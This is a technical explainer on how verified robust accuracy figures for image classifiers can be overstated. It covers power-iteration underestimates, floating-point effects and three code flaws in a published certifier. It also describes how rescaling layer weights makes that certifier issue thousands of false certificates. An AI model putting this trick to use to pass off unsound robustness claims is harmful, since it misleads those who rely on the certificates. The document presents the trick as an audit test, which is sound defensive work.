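# Why verified robust accuracy can be misreported: errors in certifier code, proofs and arithmetic

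## What a verified robust accuracy figure claims and what it depends on

Verified robust accuracy (VRA) measures how well a neural network classifies inputs that someone may have tampered with. It is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a program has certified that no change up to a stated size will alter the network's answer. Researchers report it mainly for image classifiers, which take the pixel values of a picture and compute one score per class, such as one for each digit from 0 to 9. The network's answer is the class with the highest score.

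Verified robust accuracy exists as a measure because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly, often invisibly to a person, so that the network misclassifies them. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) mentions the risk that a car's vision system overlooks a pedestrian. An engineer can search for adversarial examples by attacking the network, but if the search finds none, a better one still might. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), reports that many defences withstood the attacks of their day but were broken by later ones. Certification tries to prove that no change within a set limit will make the network misclassify the input, whatever method the attacker uses.

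### Robustness, certificates and soundness

Let x be an input and ε (epsilon) a positive number, the perturbation radius. A network is robust at x within ε if every input x′ whose distance from x is at most ε gets the same answer as x:

‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε implies class(x′) = class(x).

An x′ that breaks the rule is a counterexample. The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Published figures use both, so a radius means little unless the reader knows which norm it uses.

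A certifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a radius, and either issues a certificate of robustness or declines. It is sound if it never certifies an input that is not robust, and complete if it certifies every input that is. A false certificate is one issued for an input that has a counterexample within the radius. Either property is easy to get without the other. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that an attack already gives a complete method, which is to search for a counterexample and answer "robust" if the search finds none. This method certifies every robust input, but it is not sound because it also certifies non-robust inputs whose counterexamples the search misses. A program that always declines is sound, but Murray (2026) calls such a certifier vacuous in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point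 Execution*. A useful certifier is sound and still certifies a good part of the test set.

### Accuracy, certified rate and VRA

Suppose a network classifies eight of ten test images correctly. The certifier issues certificates for seven images, six of which the network classifies correctly. Accuracy is then 80%, the certified rate is 70%, and the VRA is 60%. The seventh certificate is valid, but it covers a wrong answer. The network classifies a 4 as a 9, and no change to the image within the radius would alter that prediction.

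*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) defines VRA as the fraction of points that are both correctly classified and certified robust. An extreme case shows why both conditions are needed. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical classifier that gives every input the same class. No perturbation can change its output, so every input is certified robust. On a test set with ten equally common classes, that classifier would have a certified rate of 100% and a VRA of 10%.

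The gap can be large in ordinary networks too. Murray reports an accuracy of 57.74%, a certified rate of 46.12% and a VRA of 35.95% for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. These figures ignore rounding in the network. On HIGGS, a physics task of telling two kinds of particle collision apart, the certified rate (82.88%) is higher than the accuracy (71.91%), and the VRA is 62.69%. The difference between the certified rate and the VRA means that about one HIGGS test input in five has a certificate for a wrong answer.

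Definitions of the certificate also differ. Murray compares the network's answer at every x′ in the ball with its answer at x, whereas Li and colleagues compare it with the true label. Under the second definition, a misclassified image can never be certified, so the certified share of the test set is already the VRA. A paper that reports "percent verified" could be using either definition.

### How a program certifies an input

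Lipschitz certification rests on a limit to how fast the scores can change. Take a network that alternates matrix multiplications M₁, …, Mₙ with ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers by zero, and feed it two inputs x and x′. Multiplying by a matrix M stretches the difference between two vectors by at most the spectral norm ‖M‖, which is by definition the largest such stretch. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. So after the first n − 1 layers the two signals differ by at most ‖M₁‖ × … × ‖Mₙ₋₁‖ times the original distance. The last layer computes each score from one row of Mₙ. The margin, meaning the score of the chosen class j minus the score of a competitor i, therefore depends only on the difference between rows j and i, and it can change by at most the length of that difference times what has arrived from below. Multiplying everything together gives a Lipschitz constant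 for the margin:

L = ‖Mₙ[j] − Mₙ[i]‖ × ‖Mₙ₋₁‖ × … × ‖M₁‖.

The margin can fall by at most L × ε within a radius ε. If the margin is greater than L × ε for every competing class, none of their scores can reach the predicted class's score, and the program issues the certificate. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) gives the derivation in this form.

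For example, suppose two hidden layers have spectral norms 2 and 1.25 and the row difference has length 2, so that L = 5. Suppose also that the margin over the nearest competitor is 3 and the other competitors are too far behind to matter. At ε = 0.3 the margin can fall by at most 1.5, so the chosen class stays ahead and the input passes. At ε = 0.7 the bound allows a fall of 3.5, so the input is not certified. The threshold is ε = 0.6. The check is sound but not complete, so there may be no counterexample at 0.7. L assumes that every layer stretches the perturbation as much as possible in the worst direction, which may never happen near this input.

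How much this pessimism lowers verified accuracy depends on how the network was trained. Leino and colleagues found that the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a normally trained CIFAR-10 network exceeded ten million, which is far too large for certification to work. The bound was about 16 for networks they trained to keep it small. Once the bound has been computed, certifying an input takes little more computation than classifying it.

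Verifiers, by contrast, analyse the whole network afresh for each input. The fastest ones propagate bounds. They start from a range for each pixel, say 0.49 to 0.51, and compute, layer by layer, a range that contains every value each neuron could take. If the resulting lower bound on the margin is above zero, the input is robust. Plain ranges grow quickly because they ignore how neurons' values depend on one another, so better tools use linear formulas instead of fixed numbers. Where the bounds are still too loose, branch and bound splits the problem, for example by whether a certain ReLU's input is negative or positive, and bounds each case separately. Other verifiers translate the network into a system of constraints and use a general-purpose solver to check whether any counterexample satisfies them all. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2025, combines these techniques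 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Splitting and solving can be complete in principle, but the exact problem is NP-complete and no known method solves it quickly for every network, so each problem in the competition has a time limit.

Randomised smoothing needs no knowledge of the network's internals. It certifies a new classifier built around the network, which assigns x the class that the network gives most often when random noise is added to x. As *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes, the program classifies many noisy copies of the input, takes the most frequent class, and computes a lower confidence bound on that class's true probability. If the bound is above one half, a theorem converts it into an ℓ2 radius; otherwise the program abstains. In *Certified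 Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, so they call their result an "approximate" certified accuracy. Leino and colleagues found that smoothing took about ten hours to certify the CIFAR-10 test set, while their Lipschitz check took 0.4 seconds.

### What an attack can prove about a VRA

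Between what a certifier can prove and what an attack can break lies a quantity that nobody can usually compute for a large network: the true robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and at which it really is robust. A sound certifier only ever certifies robust inputs, though it may miss some, so the VRA cannot exceed the true robust accuracy. An attack can only succeed where a counterexample exists, so every input that counts towards the true robust accuracy survives it. Hence

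VRA ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Leino and colleagues report both bounds on robust accuracy: the verified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. Their attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the input in many small steps, each chosen to lower the network's confidence in the correct class, and moves the input back into the ball whenever it leaves. The MNIST dataset in the table is a collection of handwritten digits.

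| Network and ℓ2 radius | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | VRA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, robust training, 0.3 | 99.0 | 97.8 | 95.7 |
| MNIST, robust training, 1.58 | 97.0 | 81.9 | 62.8 |
| CIFAR-10, robust training, 36/255 | 77.0 | 69.2 | 58.4 |
| CIFAR-10, normal training, 36/255 | 85.7 | 31.9 | 0.0 |

If these certificates are sound, the true robust accuracy in the third row is between 58.4% and 69.2%. The gap most likely exists because the attack missed some counterexamples and the certifier failed to certify some robust images.

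The ordering also gives the simplest test of a reported figure. If the VRA comes out above the accuracy under attack, for the same network, images, norm and radius, something is wrong. Tobler and colleagues produced a glaring case, in which a published certifier reported a VRA of 98.42% although attacks refuted 8,682 of its certificates. Before blaming the certifier, one should make sure that the attack itself is in order, by recomputing the distance between the two inputs and running the network on both again. (With smoothing, the attack has to target the smoothed classifier, and the ordering holds only up to the accepted chance of error.)

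Passing this test proves little about whether a certifier is sound. For the network in the last row of the table, a broken certifier could report a VRA of 30%, below the 31.9% that survived the attack, even though the Lipschitz check could certify none of the correctly classified images. Comparing image by image is much better, because a single certified image with a genuine counterexample refutes soundness whatever the totals are. A small gap between VRA and accuracy under attack does not establish soundness either. Tobler and colleagues certified 95.74% of the MNIST test images, only 1.72 percentage points below the share that withstood all their attacks. This is good evidence that their certifier is not needlessly strict, but other evidence is needed to show that its certificates are true.

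### The links that have to agree

The certificate in the worked example reduced to one comparison, 3 > 5 × 0.3. Whether that comparison guarantees anything about a network in use depends on a chain of five links.

A verified robust accuracy figure depends first on a theorem, which has to be true and whose assumptions the network has to satisfy. The derivation above covers matrix multiplications and ReLU, so any other kind of layer needs its own argument. The figure also depends on the algorithm, which has to compute what the theorem requires, an upper bound on how much each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. Programs find spectral norms by repeated approximation, and if the approximation settles at 4.9 when the true constant is 5, it is very accurate but is not an upper bound.

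A verified robust accuracy figure depends on the code implementing the verification algorithm correctly. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen et al., 2024) stresses that even a rigorously designed verifier can be made unsound by ordinary programming errors, which are hard to notice. A false certificate looks the same as a true one, and for hard problems nobody knows the right answer in advance.

The last two links concern arithmetic. Soundness proofs mostly assume real arithmetic, which is exact, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a fixed number of digits. Murray explains that this rounding affects both the certifier's own calculation (here the 5, the product 5 × 0.3 and the comparison) and the network's calculation of the scores behind the 3. Using exact arithmetic in the certifier removes rounding errors from its own calculation but not from the network's scores.

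The result of a floating-point sum can depend on the number format and the order of the operations, although neither matters in real arithmetic. The common format float32 keeps 24 binary digits of a number, so the next number it can hold after 2²⁴ (16,777,216) is 16,777,218. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ therefore gives 2²⁴ again, and, in an example from Szász and colleagues, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0. The result is 1 in float64, which keeps 53 binary digits, and also in float32 if the subtraction is done first, as in 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1.

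A network's scores are long sums of products. Graphics processors split these sums into parts and add the parts in whatever order is fastest, and the order affects how the result is rounded. The deployed network is therefore a slightly different function from the one on paper, and it may differ between machines. Rounding errors are usually tiny, and in the worked example they would have to use up a slack of 1.5 to matter. But soundness must hold for every input, including one that passes the check by such a small margin that rounding could change the result.

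The deployed network can differ from the certified one for reasons besides rounding. Most verifiers read networks in an exchange format called ONNX, and Cordeiro and colleagues describe the conversion into it as largely manual and unverified. ONNX also does not record the order of operations, and the software that runs the model may merge layers or choose a different method for the same calculation. Most publications still implicitly assume that a guarantee for the converted copy also holds for the original. Cordeiro and colleagues call this the implementation gap.

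### Misleading figures from a sound certifier

All five links can hold and the reported percentage can still mislead, because its meaning depends on a radius, a norm and a denominator.

The units of the radius are easy to get wrong. Image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Most papers rescale this to the range from 0 to 1, which is why a radius may be written as 36/255, or 0.141. Many networks then subtract an average and divide by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25 and the certifier applies the radius 0.141 after this step, the certificate covers a radius of only 9/255 on the 0 to 1 scale, a quarter of the stated radius. Cordeiro and colleagues count input normalisation among the causes of what they call the embedding gap, the difference between a property of the real problem and a property of the vectors that the network receives. Standardised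 units are sometimes the only sensible ones. The HIGGS inputs, for example, are physical quantities with no common scale. Murray states that the radius of 0.1 for that task is in standardised units, which a reader needs to know to interpret the 62.69% figure.

Confusing one norm with another causes larger errors, because two papers that both report "MNIST, ε = 0.3" may describe tasks of very different difficulty if they use different norms. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. An ℓ2 radius of 0.3 lets an attacker change a single pixel by 0.3. If every pixel changes by the same amount d, the ℓ2 distance is 28 × d, so d can be at most 0.0107, which is under three of the 255 brightness steps. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 would allow a change of 76 steps in every pixel at once.

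Murray compared a Lipschitz certifier, which uses the ℓ2 norm, with ERAN, which uses the ℓ∞ norm. Murray gave ERAN the largest ℓ∞ box, of radius 0.0107, that fits inside the ℓ2 ball. Ignoring rounding in the network, VRA on MNIST was 97.09% for ERAN and 95.40% for Murray's Lipschitz certifier. ERAN's figure is higher but covers a smaller set of input changes, so the two figures do not show which tool is stronger.

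A VRA figure also depends on how many test images were used and how they were chosen. Cohen and colleagues certified the full CIFAR-10 test set but only 500 images from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and they disclosed this. With 500 randomly chosen images, a VRA near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points, which is larger than many claimed improvements. The error can be larger if the images were picked by hand or are the first few hundred in a file sorted by class.

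Images can also drop out of the count later. When a verifier runs out of time on an image, the image is not certified, and leaving it out of the total raises the figure. Leaving out misclassified images also raises it. In the ten-image example, this turns 6 out of 10 into 6 out of 8, and the VRA rises from 60% to 75%. Reporting the certified rate as the VRA would have given 70%. On HIGGS the same slip would add 20 points. Reporting the accuracy, the certified rate and the VRA together, all over the same stated number of inputs, avoids these errors.

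### What a correct certificate leaves open

A correct certificate establishes that the network's answer stays the same throughout the ball around one input. Cullen and colleagues argue that people read more into certificates than this, and that the word "guarantee" encourages them to. On a test set, researchers can count the certificates that belong to correct answers because each image has a known label. They can't do this in deployment, where inputs have no labels and an attacker may already have altered them. If an altered image lies deep enough inside the region of the wrong class, it also receives a certificate.

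The ball also leaves out much of what an attacker might do. Rotating or shifting a picture slightly changes many pixels by a lot, and the result usually falls outside any radius that certifiers can handle. The ball doesn't cover tampering with the training data or stealing the model either. Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates can help attackers, who can use a certified radius to skip the region where searching is pointless. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

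## Checking a Lipschitz certifier: the direction of the bound and the code

Comparing the margin with L × ε proves robustness only if L is at least as large as the margin's true Lipschitz constant. If L is too small, the certifier can issue false certificates. The certifier computes its Lipschitz constants once and uses them for the whole test set, so one wrong constant affects every certificate counted in the reported accuracy. Checking a Lipschitz certifier therefore starts with how it computes the spectral norms used to calculate L.

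### Power iteration approaches the norm from below

The usual way to approximate the spectral norm of a matrix M is power iteration, also called the power method. It starts from a random vector v and repeatedly multiplies it by MᵀM, where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. Each multiplication turns v further towards the direction that M stretches most. The estimate at each step is ‖Mv‖ / ‖v‖, the factor by which M stretches the current v.

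The matrix M = diag(2, 1) doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, so its spectral norm is 2. M maps the start vector v = (1, 1) to (2, 1), so the length grows from √2 to √5 and the first estimate is √5/√2 ≈ 1.581. One power step turns v into (4, 1), which M stretches by a factor of 1.955. A second step gives (16, 1) and an estimate of 1.997. The estimates approach 2 but never exceed it. For any matrix, no estimate can exceed the spectral norm, because the spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector, and each estimate is the factor for one particular vector.

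Suppose this matrix is a layer of a two-class network whose margin is 2a − 3, where a is the first input coordinate. The constant 3 does not affect the Lipschitz constant, which is 2. At a = 2.485 the margin is 1.97. A correct check at ε = 1 compares 1.97 with 2 and does not certify the input. A program that stops after one power step compares 1.97 with 1.955 and issues a certificate. That certificate is false, because lowering a by 1 brings the margin to −0.03 and changes the predicted class. A second step would have prevented this error, but the program would still falsely certify an input with margin 1.998.

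The estimate also depends on the start vector. From (0, 1), power iteration on this matrix returns 1 at every step, because v has no component in the direction that M stretches most. A random start is very unlikely to have this exact problem, but in a large layer its component in that direction is usually tiny, and the method then needs many steps.

### Why Gram iteration stays above the norm

*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) introduced Gram iteration as a fast upper bound and an alternative to power iteration. The method repeatedly replaces the matrix M with MᵀM. At each stage it computes the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries), then takes one further square root for each replacement so far. For diag(2, 1), the Frobenius norm is √5, or 2.236. The next matrix is diag(4, 1), with Frobenius norm 4.123 and square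 root 2.031. The one after that is diag(16, 1), with Frobenius norm 16.03, and two square roots give 2.001.

| Steps taken | Power iteration | Gram iteration | True norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 | 2 |

Gram iteration gives an upper bound on the spectral norm of a matrix M because of two facts, which Tobler and colleagues take as axioms in their certifier. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is never smaller than its spectral norm, and the spectral norm of MᵀM is exactly the square of the spectral norm of M. The square root of an upper bound on the spectral norm of MᵀM is therefore an upper bound on the spectral norm of M.

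The singular values of the matrix show why the bound is also close. These are the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal directions, here 2 and 1, and the largest of them is the spectral norm. After n steps the Gram estimate equals

(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sᵣᵖ)^(1/p), with p = 2ⁿ⁺¹,

where s₁ is the largest singular value. The sum is at least s₁ᵖ, so the estimate is at least s₁. The sum is also at most r × s₁ᵖ, so the estimate exceeds s₁ by a factor of at most r^(1/p). For a layer with 128 neurons and 11 steps, that factor is 1.0012. In exact arithmetic, then, the estimate is at most 0.12% too high, whatever the matrix.

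Each step takes more computation than a step of power iteration because it multiplies two matrices instead of a matrix and a vector, but a certifier needs these norms only once per network, after training. Repeated squaring also makes the numbers grow or shrink quickly, so the program has to rescale them and account for its own rounding errors.

### How many power steps are enough?

Leino and colleagues use power iteration in their training method, GloRo. To save time during training, their program keeps the vector v from one step to the next and runs only a few iterations per step. They acknowledge that the resulting estimate may not be an upper bound, but consider this harmless as long as someone computes a true upper bound after training. They write that at test time power iteration "must be run to convergence".

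Convergence is hard to recognise, however. Prach (2025), in *How Many Power Iteration Steps do 1-Lipschitz Networks Need?*, shows why with a diagonal matrix that has a single entry of 1 and all others equal to 1 − δ, where δ is small. With δ = 0.01 and 65,536 rows, the size Prach assumes for an early convolutional layer, the spectral norm is 1. By Prach's formula, power iteration from a vector with equal components starts at 0.99000 and has reached only 0.99006 after 300 steps. A program that stops when the estimate settles would stop at this value. With more steps, the estimate reaches about 0.995 by step 550 and passes 0.9999 by step 800.

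An error of 1% in one layer's norm may not matter, but errors compound across layers because L is the product of all the layers' norms. For a network with 27 layers, Prach calculates that keeping the total error below 1% can take 10,000 steps per layer, and keeping it below 10% can take 1,000. Simulations with the constructed matrices agreed. (The calculation counts each multiplication by the matrix as a step, so a program that multiplies by both M and Mᵀ in each step needs about half as many.) Prach notes that many published works use far fewer steps and may therefore have overestimated the robustness of their networks.

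This is a worst case, and Prach did not measure any trained network. The argument that trained networks come close to it is that they are "optimized 'against' power iteration". Training lowers the estimate, which reduces the stretching that power iteration detects but not necessarily the stretching it misses. This is plausible, but measurements are needed to show whether it happens and how strongly.

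Prach also proves a bound on the error after a fixed number of steps, so power iteration can be used with a safety margin. The bound holds only with a certain probability, because it depends on how closely the random start vector aligns with the leading singular vector. For 27 layers of the size above and 10,000 steps per layer, the formula implies that L is at most about 4% too low, with a 0.1% chance of failure for the whole network. Raising L by 4.4% would then be enough. A failure would make L too small for the entire test set, whereas in randomised smoothing the accepted chance of error applies to each image separately.

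### Three flaws in one implementation

Even a suitable algorithm gives no guarantee if the code departs from it. Tobler and colleagues examined the published implementation of GloRo and found three flaws that can make it issue false certificates. Two are programming errors, which they reported to the developers as issues 8 and 9 in the project's public repository. Their paper mentions no reply or fix, so anyone who reuses the code should check both issues first. The third comes from floating-point arithmetic.

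The first error is in the power iteration. After each multiplication, the program should divide v by its length, which restores the length to 1 and keeps the numbers from overflowing. To avoid dividing by zero, the code adds 10⁻⁹ to the length before dividing. This makes no difference for most layers, but it can make the estimate too low when the weights are very small. For example, a layer with a single weight w = 10⁻⁵ has a spectral norm of 10⁻⁵, and multiplying by MᵀM shrinks a vector of length 1 to w² = 10⁻¹⁰. Dividing by 10⁻¹⁰ would restore the length to 1, but the code divides by 1.1 × 10⁻⁹, which leaves a length of 0.09. The next step leaves 0.009. The vector keeps shrinking, and the final estimate is 9.43 × 10⁻⁶, almost 6% too low.

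Tobler and colleagues complete the example with a second layer that has weights 1 and −1, so the two scores for an input x are wx and −wx. The margin's true Lipschitz constant is 2 × 10⁻⁵, but the code computes 1.887 × 10⁻⁵. At x = 1 the margin is 2 × 10⁻⁵, so the code certifies any radius up to 1.06. But the class changes when x falls below 0, at a distance of 1. The certificate at ε = 1.05 is therefore false, and x = −0.04, at a distance of 1.04, is a counterexample.

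The second error is in the comparison of scores. GloRo adds an extra class, ⊥, meaning "not certified". Its score should be the highest value that any competing class could reach within the radius, calculated as the competitor's score plus ε times the Lipschitz constant for that competitor and the predicted class. If ⊥ gets the highest score, the program does not certify the prediction. The code should exclude the predicted class from this calculation by replacing its entry with minus infinity, but it replaces every entry equal to the top score. This also excludes any competitor that ties with the predicted class, even though a tie leaves no margin for certification.

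If all scores are equal, the code has no other class left to compare with, so it gives ⊥ a score of minus infinity and certifies the input at every radius. Tobler and colleagues show this with a network whose scores for x are 0.9x and −0.9x. At x = 0 both scores are 0 and the input lies on the boundary between the classes, so it is not robust at any positive radius ε. The score of ⊥ should be 1.8ε, which is higher than both class scores, so the input should not be certified.

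Exact ties are probably rare among test images, so this error is unlikely to change a VRA much. But an attacker can create them. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find inputs whose scores are all zero, on networks for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Ties can also arise without an attacker. If black pixels are stored as 0, a network without constant terms, like the ones they tested, gives every class a score of zero for a completely black image.

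The third flaw appears when weights are extremely small. Tobler and colleagues built a network with two weights, plus and minus 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸, the smallest positive number that float32 can hold at full precision. The margin's Lipschitz constant is twice that number. To compute it, the program squares numbers of this size, and the result, around 10⁻⁷⁶, is too small for float32 and becomes 0. With L = 0, any positive margin passes at any radius. For the same network, the certifier that Tobler and colleagues wrote and formally verified returns 7.3 × 10⁻¹², which is far larger than the true constant but safe.

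### A reported VRA of 98.42%

The shrinking-vector error matters most because an attacker can trigger it in a network that otherwise works normally. Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST network to 98.45% accuracy without any robustness training, then repeatedly halved all weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled all weights in the last.

This rescaling leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged, because halving a ReLU's input halves its output and the doubled last layer makes up for it. The true Lipschitz constant also stays the same, because one factor in the product halves while another doubles. But the code uses power iteration only for the layers before the last. After about seventeen halvings, a layer that started with spectral norm 1 falls below 10⁻⁵, where the added 10⁻⁹ begins to distort the estimate. With further halvings, the computed norm falls faster than the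 true one, and the doubled last layer no longer compensates.

At an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, the code reported a VRA of 98.42%, which would mean that all but three of the 9,845 correctly classified test images were certifiably robust. But attacks found counterexamples for 8,682 of the certified images.

The network misclassified 155 images, which could not count towards robust accuracy. Even if all 155 were among the 8,682 refuted images, the other 8,527 refuted images were correctly classified but not robust. At most 9,845 − 8,527 = 1,318 images can therefore be both correctly classified and robust, or 13.2% of the test set, so the reported figure was at least 85 percentage points too high. If the network classified all the refuted images correctly, the limit drops to 9,845 − 8,682 = 1,163 images, or 11.6%.

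A reader who knew the field could have recognized that a VRA of 98.42% for an ordinary network was suspect without running an attack. At the same radius, Leino and colleagues reached 62.8% with robust training and 0.0% with an ordinary network.

The trick also works well as a test. The tester halves the weights and any biases of one layer in any ReLU network, doubles only the weights of the next layer, and repeats this twenty times. A correct certifier should return nearly the same Lipschitz constants and the same certificates as before. The test doesn't require an attack or a known correct answer.

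### The error on ordinarily trained networks

The gap was very small on networks that nobody had manipulated. Tobler and colleagues trained three networks with the GloRo method and compared the VRA from the original code with the VRA from their own verified certifier. The original figures were higher by 0.01 to 0.22 percentage points. Both programs apply the same comparison, and the verified one never uses a Lipschitz constant that is too small, so false certificates can have raised the VRA by at most 22 images in 10,000 on any of the three networks. Some of those 22 may be robust images that the verified program fails to certify because its constants are slightly larger.

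Tobler and colleagues conclude that the GloRo code is good enough for training, but that a verified certifier should issue the certificates for networks used in safety-critical or security-critical systems. This division makes sense because a slightly wrong constant during training can only produce a worse network. Leino and colleagues had already made the same distinction in principle.

The small gap does not settle Prach's concern about large networks, because the three networks consist of dense layers with at most 512 neurons each, while Prach's calculation assumes convolutional layers with 65,536 values. A user who downloads a network from a stranger is also still at risk, since the rescaled network looks normal except for the size of its weights.

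### What later Lipschitz networks use

Power iteration stayed in use as certified networks grew. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) reported the first VRA on ImageNet that does not depend on random sampling, 35.0% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Its network, LiResNet, is built from blocks that add a convolution's input to its output. Each block is still linear, so a single spectral norm covers it, and the paper estimates that norm by power iteration. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) reached 78.1% VRA on CIFAR-10 at the same radius. It made the dense layers orthogonal, so they preserve vector length, but kept GloRo for the convolutional layers.

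If power iteration gives an L that is 10% too low, a certificate for radius ε is still valid for 0.9ε, so the reported VRA is correct for that smaller radius. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) lists a LiResNet for CIFAR-10 with an accuracy of 81.0%, a VRA of 69.8% at 36/255 and a VRA of 56.3% at 72/255. These figures suggest that, around 36/255, reducing the radius by a tenth raises VRA by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points. An error of that size is small relative to the VRA, but it could change a ranking, since BRONet is only 0.8 points ahead of LiResNet in the same table.

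Many other designs make each layer 1-Lipschitz, meaning that the layer never moves two inputs further apart. If every layer is orthogonal, including the last, the margin's Lipschitz constant is √2 for every pair of classes, and the program doesn't need to estimate any norms. The guarantee then depends on how well the code enforces the property, which varies considerably between methods.

Some layers designed to be 1-Lipschitz still depend on power iteration. The CPL layer computes x − 2Aᵀσ(Ax)/‖A‖², where σ is the activation function, and estimates ‖A‖ by power iteration. If the estimate is 1% too low, a CPL layer with ReLU can stretch the difference between two inputs by 4%, and if it is 10% too low, by 47%. The AOL layer, by contrast, computes its scaling factors directly from the entries of AᵀA, without iteration.

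Orthogonal layers often involve an infinite series. A matrix A with Aᵀ = −A has an orthogonal exponential, exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, but a program can compute only finitely many terms. *1-Lipschitz Layer Compared* (Prach, 2024) reports that SOC, a convolution of this type, uses five terms during training and twelve when the network runs, with A scaled to a spectral norm of 1. The omitted terms then amount to just under 0.01 in training and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ afterwards. The truncation is harmless in the finished network if the evaluation switches to twelve terms.

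LipNeXt, with up to two billion parameters, is the largest of these networks. Its VRA on ImageNet is 41.2% at a radius of 36/255 and 22.4% at a radius of 1. It uses no power iteration. Training keeps each weight matrix orthogonal by multiplying it at every step by an approximate exponential of a small matrix A. For the smallest updates, the program uses I + A + A²/2. Multiplying this by its own transpose gives I + A⁴/4, whereas an exactly orthogonal matrix would give I. Each such step therefore stretches some vectors slightly and shrinks none, so the error is always in the unsafe direction. The error is less than one part in a million per step, but training takes many steps, so the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch (one pass through the training data).

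The finished matrices should then be orthogonal up to rounding. Hu and colleagues train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight binary digits of each number, and they describe no measurement of the final spectral norms. They report that leaving out the resets lowered the VRA on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 72.3%, which is evidence about training but not much evidence about soundness. The norms are worth measuring because small errors add up in a deep network. LipNeXt has 32 blocks on ImageNet, and each multiplies by three orthogonal matrices. If each of these matrices had a norm of 1.001, the bound for the whole network would rise by 10%. Gram iteration on the final weights, in a more precise format, would show how much, if at all, the norms exceed 1.

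### Errors in layers that should be 1-Lipschitz

Researchers have found layers whose code lacks the property the proof requires. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025), in *Orthogonium*, collected many published layer types into one library and wrote tests for each. The tests showed that the original version of an activation function called HouseHolder lacked a factor of 1/√2 and could stretch differences by √2. A certifier that assumes a Lipschitz constant of 1 would overstate the radius. With one such activation, a certificate for 36/255 would be guaranteed only up to 25/255, and in the worst case each additional activation divides the radius by √2 again. Boissin and colleagues corrected the function in their library but do not report whether the missing factor affected any published VRA.

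Boissin and colleagues also point out a mismatch between the proof and the code in SOC. A convolution needs values beyond the edge of the image. The proof assumes circular padding, which takes them from the opposite edge, but the code uses zeros, so the theorem does not cover the layer that runs. Boissin and colleagues write that it is hard to determine how this affects the Lipschitz constant. The mismatch is not known to have caused a false certificate.

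In a third case, the *Technical Appendix of “1-Lipschitz Layers Compared”* (2024) reports that the published code for a method called ECO did not produce 1-Lipschitz layers, at least in the architecture used for the comparison, so the paper left ECO out. Two checks that need little computation revealed the problem.

One check was to send a batch of inputs through the network and measure how widely the outputs scatter around their mean after each layer. A 1-Lipschitz layer cannot increase this scatter, because each output is at least as close to the image of the old mean as its input was to the old mean, and the scatter around the new mean is no larger than the scatter around that image. With ECO the scatter grew. The other check was power iteration on each layer after training. This estimates the layer's Lipschitz constant from below, so a value clearly above 1 proves that the layer increases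 the distance between some inputs, but a value of 1 or less does not prove that the layer is 1-Lipschitz.

Boissin and colleagues test small cases more exactly by writing out a convolution on an 8 × 8 image as one large matrix and computing all its singular values directly. An image this small also exposes padding errors, since the edges make up much of it. For activation functions, they compute the matrix of derivatives at random inputs and check its spectral norm. This can reveal a violation but cannot rule one out at inputs they did not try.

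All these tests allow some tolerance, and the acceptable amount depends on the network's depth. Boissin and colleagues accept singular values within 0.0001 of the target for most layers, and within 0.005 for some methods. Over 27 layers, an excess of 0.0001 per layer compounds to at most 0.3%, which a certifier can cover by raising L slightly. An excess of 0.005 per layer can compound to 14%, and a certificate computed with a constant of exactly 1 would then overstate its radius by the same amount.

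## Testing a verifier on problems whose answers are known

A verifier such as α,β-CROWN is harder to check than a Lipschitz certifier, because it has no short list of constants that anyone can recompute. If it answers "not robust", it can supply a counterexample, and one run of the network shows whether the counterexample is genuine. If it answers "robust", it usually supplies no evidence at all. (A few verifiers write out a proof that a separate program can check.)

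Attacking the certified images often cannot show whether a verifier is correct, because new verifiers improve on older ones by certifying images where attacks fail and other verifiers run out of time. Suppose a new verifier certifies 60% of a test set, the best older one certified 50%, and no attack breaks any of the extra certificates. These results could mean either that the new verifier is better or that it has a bug.

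### How the yearly competition decides who is right

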